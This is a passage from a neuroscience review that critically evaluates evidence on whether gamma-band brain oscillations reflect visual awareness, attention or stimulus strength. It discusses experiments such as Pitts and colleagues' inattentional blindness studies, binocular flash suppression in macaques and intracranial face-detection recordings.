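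This experiment is also difficult to use against the gateway model because attention did not improve detection. Participants detected 49.0% of cued targets and 49.5% of uncued ones. The cue had clearly worked, since alpha activity (9 to 12 Hz) fell in the expected hemisphere before the target, and it fell equally before detected and missed targets. Wyart and colleagues point out that the mask showed where the target had been, which removed the uncertainty about location that attention usually helps to reduce. There were also no competing stimuli. An early boost that had no effect on detection here could still matter where attention does improve detection, for instance in a crowded scene.

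The late shift of attention towards the uncued location is evidence for something like reverse dependence. It began about 30 ms earlier when participants had detected the target, as if becoming aware of something in an unexpected place drew their attention to it. Schurger and colleagues, however, concluded that GY's involuntary re-orienting was similar with and without awareness. One difference between the experiments that may matter is that the healthy participants always saw the mask, which could itself attract attention. It is also possible that the cumulative influence model describes the first 200 ms well and that attention and awareness affect each other after that.

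Wyart and colleagues analysed responses phase-locked to the stimulus and power from 5 to 30 Hz, so their experiment supports the separation of attention from awareness in general but does not test the 2008 finding that the two involve different gamma bands.

### Does the division into bands hold up?

The pattern seen with faint gratings, with mid-frequency gamma linked to awareness and high-frequency gamma to attention, does not hold across experiments. Vidal and colleagues (2006), in *Visual grouping and the focusing of attention*, recorded MEG while people looked at displays whose elements formed one group or two. In some conditions, people had to focus on part of the display to memorize it. Gamma related to grouping appeared at 70 to 120 Hz over the central occipital cortex, while focusing attention added gamma at 44 to 66 Hz over parietal sites. The gamma linked to attention was therefore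 in the lower band, the reverse of what the faint gratings would suggest.

| Experiment | Gamma related to attention | Other gamma effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vidal and colleagues, 2006 | 44–66 Hz, parietal | Grouping: 70–120 Hz, central occipital |
| GY, 2006 | Not tested | Awareness: 44–66 Hz, left occipito-parietal |
| GY, 2008 (Schurger and colleagues) | Around 40 Hz | Awareness: within 30–90 Hz, left parieto-occipital |
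| Faint gratings, 2008 (Wyart and Tallon-Baudry) | High-frequency gamma | Awareness: mid-frequency gamma, lateral occipital |

Gamma activity from 44 to 66 Hz was associated with attention in the experiment by Vidal and colleagues and with awareness in GY, so nobody could infer from gamma in that range which of the two was involved.

The results may be inconsistent partly because the studies used "attention" to mean different things. Vidal and colleagues asked people to select part of a display and remember it, so their lower band may involve memory. GY's attention moved involuntarily to a target in an unexpected place. In the faint-grating experiment, participants held their attention at a cued location. The stimuli and brain areas also differed. Each kind of attention may have its own gamma band, but this is a guess, because each has been tested in only one or two experiments.

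Tallon-Baudry regards synchronized oscillations as a general code for groups of neurons, much as spikes are for single neurons, and does not think any band belongs to awareness. She lists feature binding, memory and learning among the other functions that involve gamma. On her account, processes active at the same time produce gamma in distinct, narrow bands. This fits all four experiments, since the processes can be told apart within each experiment even though the bands differ between experiments. But it predicts very little, because it gives no way to know in advance which band a process will use. The gratings experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that people's awareness and attention had separate gamma correlates in that task.

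No other researchers seem to have directly repeated the experiment, crossing spatial attention with awareness of faint gratings, and found the same two bands. The nearest follow-up came from Tallon-Baudry's own group. In *Activity in the lateral occipital cortex* (2012), Liu, Paradis and colleagues showed 14 people faint coloured gratings at the threshold of contrast. Lateral occipital activity between 200 and 300 ms differed between seen and unseen gratings, which supports the location and rough timing of the awareness effect but does not test the two bands. An EEG experiment with 16 people, *Dissociable Electroencephalograph Correlates of Visual Awareness and Feature-Based Attention* (2017), found separable correlates of awareness and of attention to colour. This is further evidence for two processes, but the experiment did not test spatial attention.

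The link between gamma and attention has wider support, but findings differ on where in the visual cortex the effect arises. In monkeys, attention increases gamma most in higher visual areas such as V4, while electrodes in V1 have shown either a decrease or no change. *Spatial attention modulates visual gamma oscillations across the human ventral stream* (2018) used MEG and found that attention also affected gamma amplitude in human V1 and V2. The paper suggests that the results differ because MEG sums activity over large patches of cortex, so its gamma signal can grow when distant parts of a patch become more synchronous, even if an electrode at any one point would detect no increase.

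The claim that one gamma band tracks awareness is more doubtful. In the MEG experiment of *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence* (2016), 25 people looked at faces hidden in visual noise at a level where they should have seen them about half the time. Gamma did not differ significantly between seen and unseen faces. Many participants reported fewer faces than expected during the recording, so their criterion had apparently shifted since the first session. The smaller number of seen trials made a real difference easier to miss. The paper also acknowledges that its results concern thresholds for responding, which may differ from thresholds for awareness. Still, recordings from inside the skulls of epilepsy patients support the same conclusion. Aru and colleagues (2012), in a separate paper from their methodological one, found that gamma in higher visual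 cortex followed the sensory evidence but did not follow changes in people's reports caused by earlier exposure to the pictures.

A conference abstract, *Investigating the neural mechanisms underlying the temporal structure of visual awareness*, describes a stronger contrast. Participants viewed an illusion in which a target that stays on the screen disappears from awareness and later returns. The researchers trained programs called classifiers to infer the target's state from brain activity. Classifiers trained on gamma amplitude kept identifying the target as present while participants could not see it, and gamma patterns also carried its true features. Slow cortical potentials, which change much more slowly than gamma oscillations, instead followed what participants perceived.

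These results do not contradict the gratings experiment outright. Its stimuli were barely visible, so small fluctuations in the evidence decided whether a person saw anything, and the gamma that accompanied "seen" reports could have been following the evidence that reached the lateral occipital cortex on each trial. When an illusion made a clearly visible target vanish, the evidence stayed strong while awareness changed, and gamma followed the evidence.

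## Shapes that are seen but irrelevant to the task

In the experiments on GY and on faint gratings, the gamma that accompanied seeing may have come from remembering and reporting the stimulus. In *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014) therefore showed people shapes that they could see but did not need for their task. With scalp EEG, they measured induced gamma and the P3, a positive voltage over the top and back of the head some 300 to 600 ms after a stimulus. Many researchers regarded both as signs of conscious perception.

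### Missing a square in plain view

The method relied on inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are attending to something else. The 32 participants looked at a grid of short white lines surrounded by a red ring of eight disks. About once a second, the lines changed direction for 300 ms. In 40% of the changes some of the lines formed a square, in 10% a diamond, and in the rest no shape.

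Participants saw the same stimuli in three phases, each with 240 squares. In phase 1, they watched the ring for a disk that occasionally dimmed. A questionnaire then asked what they had noticed, and 16 of the 32 participants had missed the squares. The questions also alerted them to the shapes, and all 32 noticed the squares in phase 2, while doing the same task. In phase 3, they ignored the ring and looked for diamonds. The squares were now relevant to the task because participants had to tell them apart from diamonds, but they never had to press a button for a square, so preparing a movement could not explain the brain's response to it.

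Half the participants became aware of the squares between phases 1 and 2, while their task stayed the same. The squares became relevant to the task in phase 3, while everyone's awareness of them stayed roughly the same as in phase 2. If gamma goes with awareness, it should appear in phase 2 for people who missed the squares in phase 1, and in both phases for those who noticed them from the start.

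Gamma did neither. The table gives its amplitude at 30 to 40 Hz over the back of the head, between 360 and 440 ms after the lines changed. The values are changes in microvolts (µV) from the interval before the stimulus. The last column gives the P3 to squares minus the P3 to random lines.

| Phase and group | Gamma, squares | Gamma, random lines | Difference | p | P3 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
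| 1, missed the squares | 0.009 | 0.028 | −0.019 | .30 | 0.04 |
| 1, noticed them | −0.002 | 0.003 | −0.005 | .83 | −0.07 |
| 2, had missed them in phase 1 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.023 | .35 | 0.23 |
| 2, had noticed them in phase 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | −0.017 | .44 | 0.34 |
| 3, had missed them in phase 1 | 0.243 | −0.047 | 0.290 | .005 | 3.06 |
| 3, had noticed them in phase 1 | 0.197 | 0.003 | 0.194 | .008 | 4.10 |

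Both responses appeared only in phase 3. Participants who had noticed the squares were no worse at finding dim disks, which suggests that they did little extra work on the squares while the ring was their task.

To check that the gamma was induced, Pitts and colleagues measured how consistent its phase was from trial to trial. They used the formula for $C$, with the phase at one electrode in place of the phase difference between two sites. Consistency rose by 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between phases 1 and 3 of the experiment, both for squares and for random lines. Activity phase-locked to the stimulus therefore cannot explain a gamma response that grew only for squares.

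The recordings were sensitive enough to show a change when people became aware of the squares. Between about 200 and 300 ms, the voltage at the back of the head was more negative after squares than after random lines, but only in participants who knew the squares were there. This happened whether or not the squares were relevant to the task. The size of this negativity correlated with how often participants said they had seen squares, while gamma and the P3 did not.

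### Shapes at an attended location

In phase 2, participants saw the squares while attending to the ring around them. Gamma could have been missing because their spatial attention was elsewhere, or because the ring competed with the squares. In the second experiment, with 20 new participants, Pitts and colleagues removed the ring. The grid showed a rectangle, random lines or a few patches of red lines, each on a third of trials. For half of the experiment, participants responded to rectangles of one orientation, vertical or horizontal, and for the other half to a particular number of red patches, three or four. The two tasks were equally difficult, and the red patches appeared where the edges of the rectangles would have been, so participants had to attend to the same region in both.

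When the rectangles were relevant, gamma was 0.13 µV after a rectangle and −0.02 µV after random lines (p = .008). When participants were counting red patches, the figures were 0.02 and −0.03 µV. That difference was a third as large but also statistically significant (p = .009).

Pitts and colleagues give less weight to the smaller difference between irrelevant rectangles and random lines because the response to irrelevant rectangles alone did not differ significantly from zero (p = .33). They then describe gamma as absent for irrelevant shapes. This is too strong. Zero here is the level of gamma before the lines changed, and random lines are a better control because they changed direction just as the rectangles did. The argument from the first experiment also rests on the comparison with random lines. The published statistics imply that the difference between rectangles and random lines,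 divided by its standard deviation across participants, was about 0.65 whether or not the rectangles were relevant. The effect of irrelevant rectangles was therefore much smaller but about as consistent from person to person.

The main finding holds, since relevance did increase the gamma response to rectangles (p = .035 for the interaction), and spatial attention cannot easily explain the increase. But the experiment does not support the claim that gamma disappears entirely when people see a shape irrelevant to their task. The small remaining response could be a weak correlate of seeing the shape. It could also come from detecting an outline, which the brain may do without awareness, or from participants occasionally thinking about the rectangles. Half the participants had looked for rectangles in the first half of the session, so the shapes might have stayed somewhat important to them,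 but the order of the tasks made no significant difference to the result.

Red patches also produced gamma, but at 60 to 80 Hz, between 200 and 280 ms and lower on the back of the head. Like the response to rectangles, this gamma appeared only when the patches were relevant. Pitts and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. The response to relevant patches had about twice the frequency of the response to relevant rectangles, which is a further reason not to identify a mental process with a fixed band.

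### Shapes more and less like the target

In the first two experiments, gamma and the P3 appeared and disappeared together, so they might have reflected a single process. Pitts and colleagues ran a third experiment with 20 people to separate the two signals. The shapes were rectangles and ellipses, each vertical or horizontal, and one of the four was the target. If the target was a vertical ellipse, the horizontal ellipse resembled it most, the vertical rectangle less and the horizontal rectangle least.

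The P3 was 10.5 µV for the target, 4.5 µV for the same shape in the other orientation, 3.1 µV for either version of the other shape, and 2.0 µV for random lines. Gamma was about equal for all four shapes and did not rise for random lines.

Pitts and colleagues suggest that this gamma reflects holding visual information in working memory when the task requires it, and that the P3 reflects how people then use that information, such as by comparing it with the target. On this account, gamma appears for anything in the same category as the target. People looking for an ellipse have to check a horizontal rectangle because it is also an outline shape, but people counting red patches have no reason to check outlines.

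Taken alone, the third experiment also fits the view that gamma goes with awareness. Participants presumably saw all four shapes, the random lines contained no shape, and gamma was higher for all four shapes than for the random lines. The case against this view depends entirely on the first two experiments.

### Does the gamma come after perception?

The term "post-perceptual" places this gamma after perception in the sequence of processing. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* divided the confounds into prerequisites and consequences of awareness. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* prefers "post-perceptual" to "consequence" because "consequence" suggests something that must follow from awareness, whereas a change of task can remove post-perceptual processing while people still see the stimulus.

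Pitts and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret older results. In an experiment that Tallon-Baudry described in 2003, people looked at a picture in which a Dalmatian is hard to make out, and gamma appeared only when they saw the dog. But they also had to say which way the dog was facing. Pitts and colleagues predict that people who saw the dog equally well but didn't have to report anything about it would have shown no gamma.

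There is good evidence that this gamma depends on the task, but weaker evidence that it comes after perception. Across their first two experiments, Pitts and colleagues tested shapes that were unseen and irrelevant, seen and irrelevant, and seen and relevant, but not shapes that were relevant and unseen. If the gamma belongs to a process that starts only once someone has seen the shape, it should be missing in that condition, but if it belongs to attention, it could appear there. The closest case is GY, whose gamma at around 40 Hz changed with the validity of the cue on trials where he reported no awareness. His result came from a different kind of attention in a damaged brain, so it does not refute the post-perceptual reading, but it makes it unsafe to assume that task-dependent gamma must come after perception.

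The timing of the gamma response does not settle whether it reflects attention or awareness. Pitts and colleagues acknowledge that most induced gamma begins between 200 and 400 ms and that processing before and after perception probably overlaps, so a response at 360 ms does not necessarily come after perception. Aru and colleagues, using electrodes inside the skull, attributed the gamma they recorded to processing that precedes awareness.

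Attention to a feature is a serious alternative to the working-memory explanation. The second experiment held spatial attention roughly constant, but not which feature people attended to. They attended to outlines when looking for a vertical rectangle and to colour when counting red patches. Attention to outlines could strengthen the visual cortex's response to every outline, including non-targets, which is the pattern in the third experiment. In that case, gamma would be part of how the brain selects and builds the percept. Pitts and colleagues' results do not distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, gamma follows the task more closely than it follows seeing.

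### What the missing gamma can show

The lack of gamma in phase 2 is the most important result for the argument that gamma is not a sign of awareness, but a null result is only as reliable as the instrument and the behavioural evidence behind it.

Scalp EEG is poorly suited to this purpose. According to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, electrodes inside the skull have a signal-to-noise ratio 10 to 100 times better, and scalp recordings can miss effects that are brief or involve only a small population of neurons. The published statistics can be used to estimate how large a missed effect could be. For people who first noticed the squares in phase 2, they imply a 95% confidence interval for the gamma difference of roughly −0.03 to 0.07 µV. That excludes a difference close to the 0.29 µV found in phase 3, but it does not exclude the 0.05 µV that remained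 in the second experiment. For those who had noticed the squares from the start, the upper limit is about 0.03 µV.

These intervals apply only to the frequency band and time window that Pitts and colleagues tested. They chose the window around the peak of the average over all conditions, a common way to avoid favouring one comparison. But only the relevant squares produced a clear gamma response, so the window fits that response and might not fit one that accompanied seeing. In the 2006 study of GY, the gamma that accompanied awareness was at 44 to 66 Hz, above the 30 to 40 Hz tested here. Pitts and colleagues accept that other kinds of gamma may reflect conscious activity, but add that most of the evidence for this comes from comparisons that also differ in post-perceptual processing.

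The questionnaires are another weak point. Pitts and colleagues asked about the squares only after all 240 had appeared, because asking on every trial would have drawn attention to them and ended the inattentional blindness. As a result, nobody knows how many squares each participant saw. If people in phase 2 missed most of them, gamma for the few they saw would almost vanish in the average. But if every seen square produced as much gamma as it did in phase 3, the measured difference for the group that became aware in phase 2 would mean that they saw only about one square in 12, and the top of the confidence interval would mean about one in four. Yet participants said that they had noticed the squares frequently. Missed squares explain the result better if a seen but irrelevant square produces only a little gamma, and then the dispute is again about the small effect in the second experiment.

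This is less of a concern in that experiment, because the rectangles appeared without a competing object and participants had seen examples beforehand. Even so, two more people missed the rectangles while counting red patches, and Pitts and colleagues excluded both from the analysis. Since two of the 22 people missed every rectangle they later remembered being asked about, others probably missed some.

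The opposite error, in which people saw squares in phase 1 but had forgotten them by the questionnaire, would only add to the number of seen squares without a gamma response, so it would not support gamma as a sign of visual awareness.

Pitts and colleagues also concede that attention and awareness changed together between phases 1 and 2, because people become aware of the squares by giving them some attention. The negativity at 200 to 300 ms could therefore reflect either one. This problem matters much less for gamma, which did not change between those phases.

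Eye movements are a less pressing worry. Pitts and colleagues used an average reference for their gamma analysis, which can make microsaccades look like gamma. They reply that this artefact typically covers 30 to 100 Hz, occurs at 200 to 300 ms and spreads over the front of the head. Their gamma was later, narrower in frequency and confined to the back of the head, and the electrodes near the eyes did not pick it up.

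### Removing the report

Pitts and colleagues' experiments are examples of what are now called no-report paradigms, in which people do not have to say what they see while researchers record their brain activity. To infer what people saw, some researchers use involuntary eye movements or changes in pupil size, and others compare stimuli that are too weak to see with stimuli that are strong enough. Dellert, Müller-Bardorff and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Task Relevance in Face Perception*, kept the three phases of the inattentional blindness experiment but used faces and recorded EEG and functional MRI at the same time.

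Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*, addressed the doubt about visibility more directly. They flashed line drawings of animals and objects for 33 ms between two masks, which either came directly before and after the drawing or were separated from it by 200 ms blanks. In the first half of the experiment, the 20 participants only counted occasional green circles. In the second half, they reported after every trial whether they had seen an animal, an object or nothing. They identified 98% of the drawings with blanks and reported seeing nothing on 99.6% of the trials without them.

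After the first half, participants also took a surprise memory test. They recognised 86% of the visible drawings, but said yes to only 4% of the masked ones and 3% of drawings they had never been shown. They had evidently seen and remembered the irrelevant drawings. The test was lenient, though, because each drawing appeared many times and seeing it once might have been enough.

When participants reported what they saw, the P3 was 8.0 µV for visible drawings and −0.4 µV for masked ones. When they counted circles, it was −0.4 µV for visible drawings and 0.1 µV for masked ones. A second experiment with 20 people used no masks, and participants later recognised 69% of the drawings from their names alone. A P3 still appeared only when they had to report. These experiments support the P3 result of Pitts and colleagues, with much better evidence that people saw the stimuli.

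Cohen and colleagues filtered out everything above 25 Hz, so this experiment could not have tested gamma, although it is sometimes taken to settle the matter for gamma as well. They list a late burst of gamma among the proposed signatures of consciousness that a no-report design might still find. Some late activity did not depend on the report, since visible drawings produced a response over the front and centre of the head between about 600 and 800 ms in both halves of the experiment.

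*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes a video-game experiment with a similar result. A classifier sorted the trials without a report by whether the player had probably seen the stimulus, and these trials showed no sign of the P3. Two earlier responses remained, a negativity at about 220 to 270 ms and a further change between 320 and 550 ms, partly over the front of the head. The later one overlaps with when Pitts and colleagues found gamma, so lateness alone is a poor reason to call a response post-perceptual. In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) still describe it as contested whether later responses reflect conscious content independently of the task. These experiments measured voltages averaged over trials, which contain no induced gamma.

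A person with nothing to report can still think about what is on the screen, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the bored monkey problem. An undemanding task, such as counting a few green circles over a minute or more, leaves room for idle thought, so removing the report does not remove all post-perceptual processing. A gamma response that persists without a report, such as the small response to irrelevant rectangles, may therefore reflect that processing rather than awareness. A response that disappears is harder to explain away, provided the instrument could have detected one.

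### Newer gamma results from inside the skull

Pitts and colleagues recommended showing patients with implanted electrodes visible stimuli that were irrelevant to their task. The large joint test of two theories of consciousness later used this design. *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports* (Stockart, Msheik and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent gamma result from patients who did not have to report what they saw. The team recorded from electrodes in the brains of 29 patients in three preregistered experiments. The patients looked at faces so faint that they often missed them.

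In the first experiment, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. Stockart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen faces by high-gamma activity, a broadband signal that largely reflects the firing of nearby neurons. The same classifiers worked in a second experiment, where patients had to delay their answers. In the third, patients gave no report, and the faces were shown at two strengths, one more visible than the other. The classifiers could distinguish the two strengths by activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not by activity in the parietal or frontal cortex.

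High-gamma activity in the ventral visual cortex therefore does not depend on people reporting what they see, which limits the post-perceptual interpretation of gamma. The result is weaker evidence about awareness, because the faces in the experiment without report differed physically, and stronger faces should produce more firing in the visual cortex even if awareness has nothing to do with it. Pitts and colleagues also measured a different signal, a brief response in a narrow band rather than broadband activity. Their 30 to 40 Hz response could be post-perceptual even if the high-gamma activity is perceptual.

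*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes another experiment with the opposite result. Nine patients looked at a ring whose contrast changed several times. At one point the ring always had the same contrast, but it was visible after a fainter ring and invisible after a stronger one, because the visual system had adapted. Patients did not have to report whether they saw it then. High-gamma activity at sites in the occipital, temporal and frontal lobes rose when the ring became invisible and fell when it was visible. Patients did have to report when the ring finally went away, so its apparent disappearance may have been the event they were watching for. If so, high-gamma activity tracked relevance to the task, even though that meant a stronger response when patients saw nothing. But the contrast of the preceding ring also differed between the two conditions, and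 adaptation to it could have produced some of the effect.

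## Varying what is seen while the task stays the same

Pitts and colleagues kept their shapes visible and changed whether people needed them for the task. Several other teams kept the task the same and varied whether people could see the stimulus. Their experiments contain the best evidence that gamma accompanies awareness. They also suggest a third explanation, in which gamma varies with the strength of the stimulus and is related to seeing only because people see strong stimuli more often.

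None of these teams manipulated attention, so it may still have drifted between trials, and a stimulus that people can see may attract it.

### Masked words

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, recorded scalp EEG while 15 people pressed a button to indicate whether two words were the same. The first word appeared for 33 ms between two masks, and the second followed about half a second later. Changing the brightness of the masks made the first word either visible or invisible. Participants were correct on 94.5% of trials with visible words and on 52.2% with invisible ones, which was no better than chance.

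The invisible words still had some effect on the brain. Twenty other people sorted visible words by meaning and were 15 ms faster when an invisible word from the same category came just before each one.

Gamma power at 50 to 57 Hz was similar after visible and invisible words, but phase synchrony between electrodes was higher after visible words. This difference occurred 80 to 130 ms after the word appeared, in synchrony averaged over all pairs of the 64 electrodes (p = .044). The synchronized pairs linked occipital, parietal and frontal sites, within and between the hemispheres.

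Later, visible words also produced a larger P3-like response from 130 ms, a stronger 5 to 6 Hz rhythm over the front of the head while people held the word in memory, and more gamma power and synchrony around the time the second word appeared. Melloni and colleagues propose that the brief early synchrony gives a word access to consciousness and that the later activity reflects memory and expectation. They leave open whether the early synchrony is the correlate of experience or only starts the process that leads to it.

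Scalp recordings can show false synchrony because the signal from one source in the brain reaches many electrodes. Melloni and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their result. Gamma power did not rise, as it should have if one source had become stronger. A signal from one source would have reached all the electrodes at once, but the phase differences were scattered and not centred on zero. Synchrony did not weaken with distance between electrodes, as it would have with a single source. The effect also came too early to be the microsaccade artefact.

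The statistical evidence is less convincing. Melloni and colleagues searched a wide range of times and frequencies for differences before testing the ones they found, so a p value of .044 is weak support for any one difference. Each estimate of synchrony also used 128 ms of signal, so the 80 ms starting time is uncertain by tens of milliseconds.

Attention probably did not differ between visible and invisible words before they appeared, because the two kinds of trial came in random order. It could have differed afterwards, because a readable word could attract attention and only a readable word was useful for the comparison. The synchrony might therefore reflect a relevant word being passed to the areas that had to remember it. Stimulus strength could also explain the synchrony. Melloni and colleagues subtracted the brain's response to the masks alone, which removes the direct effect of the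 masks' brightness but cannot restore the response to a word that a mask has interrupted.

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, made a similar comparison with electrodes inside patients' brains. Unmasked words increased synchrony between distant sites, but masked words did not. The increase came between 300 and 500 ms and was in the beta band, which lies below gamma. They found no increase in the high-gamma band. This supports the idea that seen words synchronize distant areas, but not that they do so through gamma.

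Other studies offer partial support for the link. Fahrenfort, Snijders and colleagues (2012), in *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning*, found that visible and invisible faces produced patterns in the ventral visual cortex so similar that one could be used to detect the other. Only visible faces changed the synchronization of oscillations. Castelhano, Rebola and colleagues (2013), in *To Perceive or Not Perceive*, found larger changes at 30 to 75 Hz, and more phase synchrony at high frequencies, when people perceived an object. In a study of touch, *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* (2018), gamma synchrony fell below baseline after touches that people failed to detect. Perhaps the brain sometimes uncouples areas to keep a weak signal out of awareness, although the paper also suggests that the drop could be a signal to withhold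 a response.

### Two images and one percept

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image in the same place, and people usually see one image at a time, switching between the two. This is useful here because what the person sees changes while the images on the screen do not. In a variant called binocular flash suppression, the experimenter controls when the switch occurs by showing one eye an image for a second, then suddenly showing the other eye a different one. The person then sees only the new image for at least a second, although the old one is still on the screen.

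Panagiotaropoulos, Deco and colleagues (2012), in *Neuronal Discharges and Gamma Oscillations Explicitly Reflect Visual Consciousness in the Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, used this method with two macaques. The monkeys only had to keep looking at a small spot until the end of the trial to receive juice. They did not report what they saw, and the images, such as a monkey's face and a checkerboard pattern, did not affect the reward. To check that the suppression worked, the researchers trained another monkey to pull one of two levers according to which image it saw. It reported seeing the newer image for almost two seconds on average.

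The electrodes were in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. At 42 of the 211 recording sites, neurons fired more for one of the two images when each was shown alone. At those sites, the power of the local field potential above 50 Hz was higher when the monkey saw the preferred image. The difference was about the same size whether the other image was present but suppressed or the researchers had removed it.

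Single neurons behaved similarly. Of 577 neurons, 110 preferred one image over the other when each was shown alone. During suppression, 64 of these still fired differently depending on which image was visible, and 61 of the 64 kept the same preference. Of the 28 neurons with the strongest preferences, 25 still fired differently for the two images.

During suppression, both images were in front of the monkeys' eyes, so stimulus strength cannot easily explain why gamma depended on which image they saw. Reporting cannot explain it either, because the monkeys made no report. Of the experiments that link gamma power to awareness, this one best controls for stimulus strength and reporting.

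It does not deal with attention. The monkey always saw the image that had just appeared, and sudden events attract attention, so awareness and attention probably went to the same image on every trial. The suppressed image had also been on the screen for a second longer, so the neurons that preferred it may have adapted.

It is also unclear whether the signal was a rhythm. Power increased at all frequencies above 50 Hz, without a distinct peak, at sites the researchers had chosen because of their spikes, which is typical of broadband gamma. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues checked whether spikes had leaked into the field potential. The spikes had very little power at these frequencies, and when the researchers fed recorded spikes through their equipment, nothing appeared in the field-potential channel. Direct contamination is therefore unlikely, but the broad increase in power may still reflect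 greater local activity rather than a gamma rhythm.

The result also depends on the brain area. In V1 and V2, only 20 to 25% of neurons fire more when the monkey sees their preferred image, compared with almost 90% in parts of the temporal cortex. Gamma in early visual areas also changes little with the percept. In the thesis that includes this experiment, *Neurophysiological Investigation of the Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kapoor (2015) suggests that prefrontal gamma may reflect input from the temporal lobe. In cats, however, gamma synchrony in one rivalry experiment showed which of two images the animal perceived, according to the review *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*. In monkeys, gamma seems to follow the percept in the areas where spikes do, possibly just because an area's gamma power rises when its neurons receive strong input.

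### Clearer pictures and familiar pictures

Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, reasoned that if gamma accompanies awareness, it should increase whichever method the experimenter uses to make a picture easier to see.

Six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes looked at grey photographs of people, each shown for 150 ms with visual noise added at one of two levels. The patients already knew half of the photographs from studying them without noise. One second after each noisy photograph, they answered whether the person was a man or a woman, and then whether they had seen a person at all. Some photographs showed only a background. In 44 such trials, patients claimed to see a person 1.5 times on average, so they were not just guessing "yes".

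Patients saw the person more often when there was less noise (p = .004) and when they had studied the photograph (p = .041). The two gains did not differ significantly in size, but six patients are too few to show that they were equal. The researchers found the same two effects in 24 healthy people.

Of the 62 electrodes they examined over the visual cortex, seven responded more strongly to photographs with a person than to backgrounds. Gamma from 70 to 150 Hz at these seven electrodes behaved as follows:

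| Comparison | Electrodes with higher gamma |
|---|---|
| Person seen, compared with not seen, at the same noise level | 5 of 7 |
| Less noise, compared with more noise | 6 of 7 |
| Studied photograph, compared with a new one | 0 of 7 |

The second and third comparisons suggest that gamma follows the quality of the information in the picture. This could also explain the first comparison, because even at a fixed level of noise the visual cortex will process some photographs better than others, and people are more likely to see those. On its own, the first comparison would have supported the conclusion of Fisch and colleagues (2009) that gamma goes with awareness, which is the claim Aru and colleagues were testing.

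The lack of an effect of studying on gamma is weaker evidence than it looks. Aru and colleagues calculated that they had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 30% change in gamma. But their calculation added the change to every trial, whereas studying can affect gamma through awareness only on trials where it lets patients see a photograph they would otherwise have missed. If gamma is 30% stronger for seen photographs, patients see about half of the new ones, and studying helps them see another 15 in every 100, average gamma would rise by only about 4%, which the test could easily have missed.

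The same calculation strengthens the other result. If reducing the noise affected gamma only by helping people see, it too would have changed the average by only a few per cent. But the effect was clear at six of the seven electrodes, so gamma must have followed the quality of the picture more directly.

Studying the photographs may also have changed what patients said more than what they saw. Someone who recognizes a background may remember that a person was standing there and answer "yes". Aru and colleagues reply that they asked about perception, and that eight other people gave studied photographs higher ratings on an 11-point scale of how clearly they had perceived the person. But memory could raise those ratings too. If it did, we would not expect gamma to change, whatever its relationship to awareness.

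Attention may explain part of the difference between seen and unseen photographs. The questions were the same for every photograph, so task relevance was constant, but a patient's attention could still have drifted. If studied photographs also helped patients attend to the right place, that attention had no measurable effect on gamma here.

### Faces in noise

Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, tested whether gamma could change when awareness did not. Any image can be broken down into striped patterns of different widths and orientations. Perry scrambled photographs of faces by shifting the positions of the stripes without changing their strength, so the face gradually disappeared but the contrast and amount of fine detail stayed the same. The noise in Aru and colleagues' photographs had changed the amount of fine detail, which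 might have affected gamma.

A preliminary test determined how much scrambling would let each of the 25 participants detect a face on 0.5%, 50% or 99.5% of trials. During the MEG recording, they saw 100 images at the hardest level, 200 at the middle one (the threshold) and 100 at the easiest, each for 500 ms, and answered whether there had been a face. Perry excluded three people who reported too few faces at threshold. He then measured gamma (50 to 90 Hz) from the underside of the visual cortex between 100 and 500 ms after the image appeared.

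The table gives the 97.5% confidence intervals for the differences in gamma amplitude, in percentage points relative to the period before the image. A positive number means gamma was stronger in the condition named first.

| Comparison | What differed | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold face seen, compared with threshold face missed | Awareness | −1.6 to 1.3 | −1.4 to 3.1 |
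| Clear face seen, compared with threshold face seen | Strength of the evidence | 1.0 to 4.1 | 0.6 to 4.9 |
| Threshold face missed, compared with hardest image, no face seen | Strength of the evidence | 1.2 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 2.8 |

The last row is the most informative because gamma rose with the evidence for a face even when people said there was none. This increase was therefore probably not a consequence of seeing a face. However, many participants had become more reluctant to answer "yes", so they may have glimpsed some of the faces they reported not seeing.

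The first row shows no sign of an effect of awareness, but the experiment could not have detected a small one. In the left hemisphere, any such effect was probably smaller than the effects of evidence, which were around 2.5 points. The right hemisphere is less clear because the interval includes a difference as large as the effects of evidence. Perry acknowledges that he could have missed subtle differences, yet he also writes that his results and Aru and colleagues' together show that gamma "can be fully dissociated from perceptual awareness". For gamma power in the visual areas they examined, the results support a strong influence of the stimulus and at most a weak one of awareness, but they do not rule out a link.

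Participants looked for a face on every trial, so the task gave them no reason to attend differently. If drifting attention had affected both gamma and detection, gamma should have been stronger for seen faces than for missed ones. It wasn't, so drifting attention probably had little effect. But attention could still contribute to the last row, because a faint face may attract attention without being seen, as targets did in GY's blind field. A design that varies the evidence without controlling attention cannot rule this out.

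### A prerequisite or a consequence of seeing

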